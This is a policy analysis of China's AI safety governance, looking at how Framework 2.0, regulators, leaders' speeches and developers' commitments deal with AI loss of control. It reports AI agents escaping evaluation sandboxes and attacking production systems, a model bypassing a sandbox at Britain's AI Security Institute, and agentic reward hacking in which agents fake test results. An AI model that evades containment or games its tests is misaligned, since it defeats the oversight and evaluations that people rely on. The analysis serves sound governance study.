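- The model law that Zhou Hui's team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published in 2023 would require a licence to develop, and not only to offer, AI on a "negative list" of high-risk products and services.
- An updated expert draft from 2025 added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

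The 2024 draft does not clearly cover models used only inside a company. Articles 7 and 9 refer to the safety of AI "products and services", and a company could argue that a model its own engineers use is neither. A court might disagree, since the draft also regulates use, but adding a sentence on models used in research would settle the matter. Whistleblower protection could be especially useful for such models, because employees may be the only people outside management who know that an unreleased model has escaped.

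### Could a filing standard reach internal use?

A standard that the CAC enforces through service filing could cover some internal use, but only of models connected with a public service. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for research until June and files it in July for a public chatbot. A revised standard could require the results of self-replication tests from January and the logs of the agents that ran on the model. The company would then have to start testing in January to have those results to submit.

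The standard could also cover models that generate training data. Developers often train a small public model on answers from a stronger internal model. Since providers must already account for their training data, assessors could ask which model wrote those answers and whether anyone had tested it for loss of control.

The legal basis is weak for models used only internally, because the Interim Measures exclude such use and a recommended standard cannot widen the scope of the rule behind it. The CAC might still press a large company with several public chatbots to adopt safeguards for all its models, because the company depends on the regulator's goodwill. A laboratory without a public product would not face this pressure, nor would a company that kept its strongest model entirely separate from its products.

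Two other routes do not depend on a service being offered to the public. The agent standard, as SESEC describes it, applies to agents on devices or in the cloud that use tools to meet "user needs", and a company's engineers could count as users. Under the Standardization Law, companies may not produce, sell, import or provide products and services that do not meet a mandatory standard. A laboratory that builds an agent for its own use arguably produces it, even if it does not sell it. The final text would need to specify whether in-house tools are included, and regulators would need a way to learn that they exist.

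Ethics review already applies to research, and reviewers have to consider whether a technology is controllable. As with the Interim Measures in 2023, this duty is binding but nobody has specified the tests. If TC260 published a document on testing for self-replication and containment, the authorities could ask ethics committees to use it without a new law. Geopolitechs notes that the existing system already links ethics compliance closely to algorithm filing and security assessments, so officials have experience with such links. A company's own committee would still run most reviews, and it would answer to the managers who wanted the project to go ahead.

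## Do Chinese authorities and developers act on the concern about loss of control?

Chinese leaders and regulators mention loss of control more often than they did when Framework 2.0 came out, and the CAC has begun to write rules for AI agents. Recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments probably explain this shift better than the framework does. Developers have made voluntary safety commitments but give only vague public accounts of how they keep them. When the Chinese company Z.ai held back a model for two weeks in August 2026, it cited the model's hacking ability.

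### How firmly did the drafters hold the concern?

Sheehan and Singer read the framework as advice mainly for a domestic audience, but they do not claim that the government already acts on it. They think China still puts development ahead of risk, both in words and in practice. But they see the framework's technical detail as a sign that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

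The framework's detail is only modest evidence that Chinese authorities act on the concern. A government that just wanted to look responsible could have stopped at general principles, but officials can also ignore a document that experts worked out in detail.

Sheehan asked some of the people involved what the new safety passages meant. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he summed up their position in September 2025 as having the issue on the agenda, "but we don't know what we think about it". This is a second-hand account of unnamed people, but it is believable because anyone trying to impress a foreign researcher would have sounded more certain. It also fits the tentative wording of the risk passage.

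The Chinese experts who explained the framework in public sounded more certain. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing professor, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy and considered this one of the most important changes in version 2.0. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, so the regulator was at least comfortable with this reading. But his laboratory does research on these risks and stands to gain if officials take them more seriously.

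The framework has since become useful in diplomacy too. On 15 September 2026, journalists asked China's foreign ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and mentioned the previous day's release of version 3.0, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). This diplomatic use does not refute Sheehan and Singer, since a document can both guide domestic standards and improve China's image abroad. But it gives the drafters a reason to include warnings about extreme risks even if no Chinese regulator plans to act on them.

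### Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. He said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained his first known reference to 失控 (loss of control) as a risk of AI in particular. In January he had raised a similar concern about future technologies in general.

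Arcesati is cautious about what Xi meant, and finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about the problem that alignment researchers study, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Chinese policy documents have long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi's speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that leaned towards a broad idea of human control, including the preservation of human judgement. In this sense, doctors who let software make every diagnosis and stopped thinking for themselves would have lost control, even if the software did exactly what they asked.

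She sees one hint that they might. Xi distinguished between 内生 (inherent) and 衍生 (derivative, or secondary) risks, and "inherent" could refer to flaws in model design. But Framework 2.0 uses the same terms for two of its risk categories, and it lists escape from human control as a derivative risk. If Xi meant the terms as the framework does, they would cover loss of control without showing any special concern about model design.

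The pair of terms is the clearest link between his speech and the framework. Guo used it again in September, so it seems to have become standard official language.

The phrase about human control is weaker evidence of Framework 2.0's influence, because it is older than the framework. Premier Li Qiang had argued at the same conference in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), so the idea in Framework 2.0 may have come from him. In June 2026, Li also warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. That wording comes from an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), so it may not be exactly what he said.

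Officials and companies in China look to top leaders' speeches for guidance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that she expects more pre-release testing of models and stricter rules on what developers can release. The export controls proposed in October are a step in this direction, but they deal with technology leaving the country. Arcesati had already asked whether talk of such controls came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing know-how to foreigners.

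Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group also sees a shift. She says leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches or mention it only in passing. She attributes the change to China's progress in AI, because officials could treat the dangers of the most capable models as distant only while Chinese models lagged. A country that wants to lead on AI also has to address the concerns of other governments. Lu leaves open whether words will lead to action, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models.

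### What do regulators and security officials put first?

The most direct warning from a regulator came on 1 September 2026, at a press conference for China's cybersecurity week. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five security risks of AI. The second, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), was that "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) had emerged. Her examples were agents that escaped their sandboxes during safety evaluations and attacked real production systems.

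Framework 2.0 had described loss of control as a possible future risk, whereas Wang Lihong described a risk that had already appeared. She used the framework's word for a leap, 跃迁, but applied it to models' growing ability to find security flaws, and she did not mention self-awareness. She cited a series of recent incidents at large technology companies, which probably prompted her warning. The warning came two weeks before TC260 released version 3.0 at the same cybersecurity week, and the two are so similar that the warning is better seen as a preview of version 3.0 than as separate confirmation.

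The fifth risk on her list was "technological hegemony". Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports her complaint that some countries produce misleading test reports to discredit foreign AI. She did not name any report. Officials who distrust foreign tests may be slow to act on them. Foreign testers have seen a Chinese model behave in the way she warned about. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

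State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, has different priorities. In an article published on 13 September, he named six risks, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises as follows:

- threats to political security, such as fake videos and rumours spread by hostile forces
- more powerful cyberattacks
- large leaks of secrets and data
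- foreign monopolies that hold back other countries' technology
- strain on laws, ethics and social governance
- changes in warfare

Loss of control is not among them. When discussing cyberattacks, Chen was concerned about what American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could do to China's critical infrastructure, which is a concern about the models' users. The omission does not show that he rejects the danger of losing control, since an intelligence minister can be expected to think first of hostile states. He also called for a platform to supervise AI security and for better early warning, which could help detect an escaped model wherever it came from.

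In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT based its rankings on how severe a harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium, because they were likely and the technology was mature, although the harm was fairly small.

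This ranking gives a lot of weight to likelihood, but a low likelihood does not by itself justify a low priority. If a data leak does 1 unit of harm and has a 50% chance of happening in a given year, while a loss of control does 10,000 units and has a 0.1% chance, the expected harm is 0.5 units for the leak and 10 for the loss of control. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable probability for a loss of control. CAICT's third criterion provides a better reason for the low priority, since regulators can do more about a technology that already exists than about a hypothetical one, though this reason has become weaker since the incidents of 2026.

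*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection, presents the differing impressions of two American analysts who went to the Shanghai conference in July 2026. People close to the regulators told one of them, Alvin Wang Graylin, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He concludes that proposals for cooperation on loss of control are "unlikely to gain traction", and that work on criminals' use of AI has better prospects.

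Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. He described a growing network of institutions that test models and study extreme risks, including the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University and an institute in Beijing led by the researcher Zeng Yi. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could legally demand to see companies' models before release, or that its results affected whether regulators approved them. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

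These accounts are compatible, because Graylin was describing the priorities of regulators and companies, and Triolo those of researchers. Graylin's evidence is more relevant to what authorities and developers do, since regulators, unlike researchers, can compel a company to act. But he goes too far if he means that regulators care only about content. By early April 2026 the CAC had already proposed the mandatory standard on AI agents, whose provisions on emergency shutdown and human intervention do not concern political speech.

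Brian Tse of Concordia AI explains how both priorities can coexist. In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), he says that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", useful and ultimately manageable through regulation, so its policy has focused on present harms. Tse adds that jumps in capability, the automation of AI development and incidents that acted as "warning shots" have moved AI up the government's agenda. Officials who think this way can regulate agents that break into other people's servers without believing that AI could seize power.

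### What have developers promised?

Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary AI safety commitments in December 2024. CAICT released an updated version in July 2025 with five more signatories, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE. Concordia AI reports that the first five commitments cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security and model transparency. Under the sixth, companies now commit to preventing risks "in frontier fields", and the seventh concerns international exchange.

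Some of these commitments would help against loss of control. Good infrastructure security, for example, could stop a model from sending its own parameters to an outside server. But the sixth commitment does not define the frontier risks it refers to. Its earlier version mentioned agents and embodied AI. The update removed both, 14 months before version 3.0 of the framework gave each its own entry. In Concordia AI's summary, none of the seven commitments deals specifically with internal use or AI-run research.

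CAICT also began to collect accounts of how companies carry out the commitments, and a website summarises 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these disclosures fairly generic and said they gave little insight into what individual companies do. A company that says it tests its models before release might have tested whether they copy themselves, or might only have checked their answers to political questions. CAICT is in a good position to ask for more detail, but it has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

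The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a more specific document in July 2025, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven areas of risk, including self-replication and "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". For each area, developers are to set a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that a model must not cross. These lines divide models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
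|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control the release |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both |

This framework therefore lists AI-run research as a danger and includes a condition for stopping development, neither of which appears in published accounts of Framework 2.0. It could also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because its lines depend on what a model can do or tends to do. The first tests placed all 18 models in the green or yellow zones. For other developers, the document is only a guideline, so a company that found its best model in the red zone would have to decide for itself whether to stop, even if a rival might soon catch up.

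By autumn 2026, there were signs that more companies were working on the problem. In October, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on how DeepSeek reduces "agentic reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to do this, because customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its test results. The same work would also make its models less likely to break out of a test environment to get a better score, which is one of the examples in version 3.0.

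### Why do Chinese companies do less voluntary testing?

Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the leading Chinese developers' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of American developers'. He attributes the difference partly to regulation. Chinese companies already have to meet many legal requirements, so they do little voluntary testing, while American companies have faced few requirements and put more effort into it.

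Graylin and colleagues similarly report that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, already find the existing rules burdensome, and largely leave loss of control out of their priorities. Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. This argument serves Chinese companies, which want the limits lifted, but it is partly right, because running thousands of tests on a large model takes computing power that a company could use to train the next one.

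If Sheehan and Graylin are right, a voluntary framework is a poor way to change what Chinese developers do. A company that treats safety as compliance will do what the filing rules require, and those rules do not cover self-replication. The same attitude would make a binding rule more effective, since companies that already prepare thousands of test questions for the CAC would probably also test for loss of control if their filing depended on it.

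### What does independent monitoring show?

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tests models for four kinds of risk and gives each a risk index. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an early report from the platform, the highest index reached by any model rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

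These figures describe the worst model so far, not the typical one. If the highest index for loss of control had been 40 and one new model scored 60, the maximum would rise by 50% even if every other new model scored 20. The report also found large differences between developers. The American GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk, while the cyber risk of the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined.

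The results for early 2026 are more relevant to the effect of Framework 2.0, because developers had had several months to respond to it. Concordia AI's headline in May was that safeguards against misuse were improving "while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". If developers had been acting on the framework's warning, there would probably have been some progress on loss of control. This evidence is indirect, since the platform has also covered American models, whose developers have no reason to follow Chinese guidance. But it fits the accounts from Sheehan and Graylin, as a Chinese company can get into trouble with its regulator for a model's harmful answer but usually not for its tendency to evade control.

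In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests could account for part of the increase.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, publishes the parameters of its models for anyone to download. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it first needed to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay.

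Timing is important for this kind of release because a company cannot recall parameters once people have downloaded them. Two weeks is short, but it is a real disadvantage when rivals release new models every few weeks. The delay therefore shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes postpone a release for safety reasons, even when no specific rule requires it.

The delay is much weaker evidence of concern about loss of control, because Z.ai was worried about what people might do with the model. The two dangers overlap, since a model that is good at hacking would also be better at breaking out of a sandbox. But a test of hacking ability shows what a model can do when told to attack, not whether it would attack on its own. The delay also applied only to the public release, so it did not limit how Z.ai's own staff could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime.

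OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than Z.ai in restricting access, by permanently requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding security flaws. Z.ai's restriction was temporary, and a permanent one would be hard to combine with publishing the model's parameters.

### What can be traced to the framework?

Much of what Chinese institutions have done is consistent with Framework 2.0 but did not result from it. Some of it predates the framework, and some has a more obvious cause.

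| Action | Date | Link to Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry safety commitments | December 2024, updated July 2025 | None, since they came first |
| Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI's risk framework | July 2025 | None, since it came first |
| Call for drafters of a standard on grading risks | September 2025 | Direct, since the standard would put the five risk levels into practice |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Probable: the CAC helped to issue them, and they also leave final decisions to people |
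| Xi's speech | July 2026 | Possible: he used two of the framework's category names |
| Delay of GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | None stated; the company cited hacking ability |
| Wang Lihong's warning | September 2026 | Partial: same regulator and some of the same language, but prompted by incidents |
| Version 3.0 | September 2026 | Direct, since it replaced version 2.0 |

The direct results of Framework 2.0 are other documents. The grading standard is still unfinished, and version 3.0 is voluntary, like the edition it replaced. The agent guidelines are the most practical of these for developers, but the CAC would probably have issued something similar even without Framework 2.0, because agents spread so quickly after late 2025.

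Experts have also influenced the framework. The Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines for AI in 2024, and his laboratory's risk framework developed from that idea. Concordia AI reports that at the July 2025 conference, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng had briefed the party's Politburo on AI that April. Version 2.0, published two months after his speech, did not mention self-improvement, but the preface to version 3.0 did so a year later and included almost the same question about human foresight and control.

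In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and stopping the deployment of a model. The committee also warned of "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", which is very close to the wording of the principle in Framework 2.0. Yet the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, which concluded that experts, and not yet top leaders, were driving the discussion. Xi's speech eight months later suggests that this has begun to change, but a laboratory that ignored the framework's advice on loss of control would still face little risk of punishment from its regulator.
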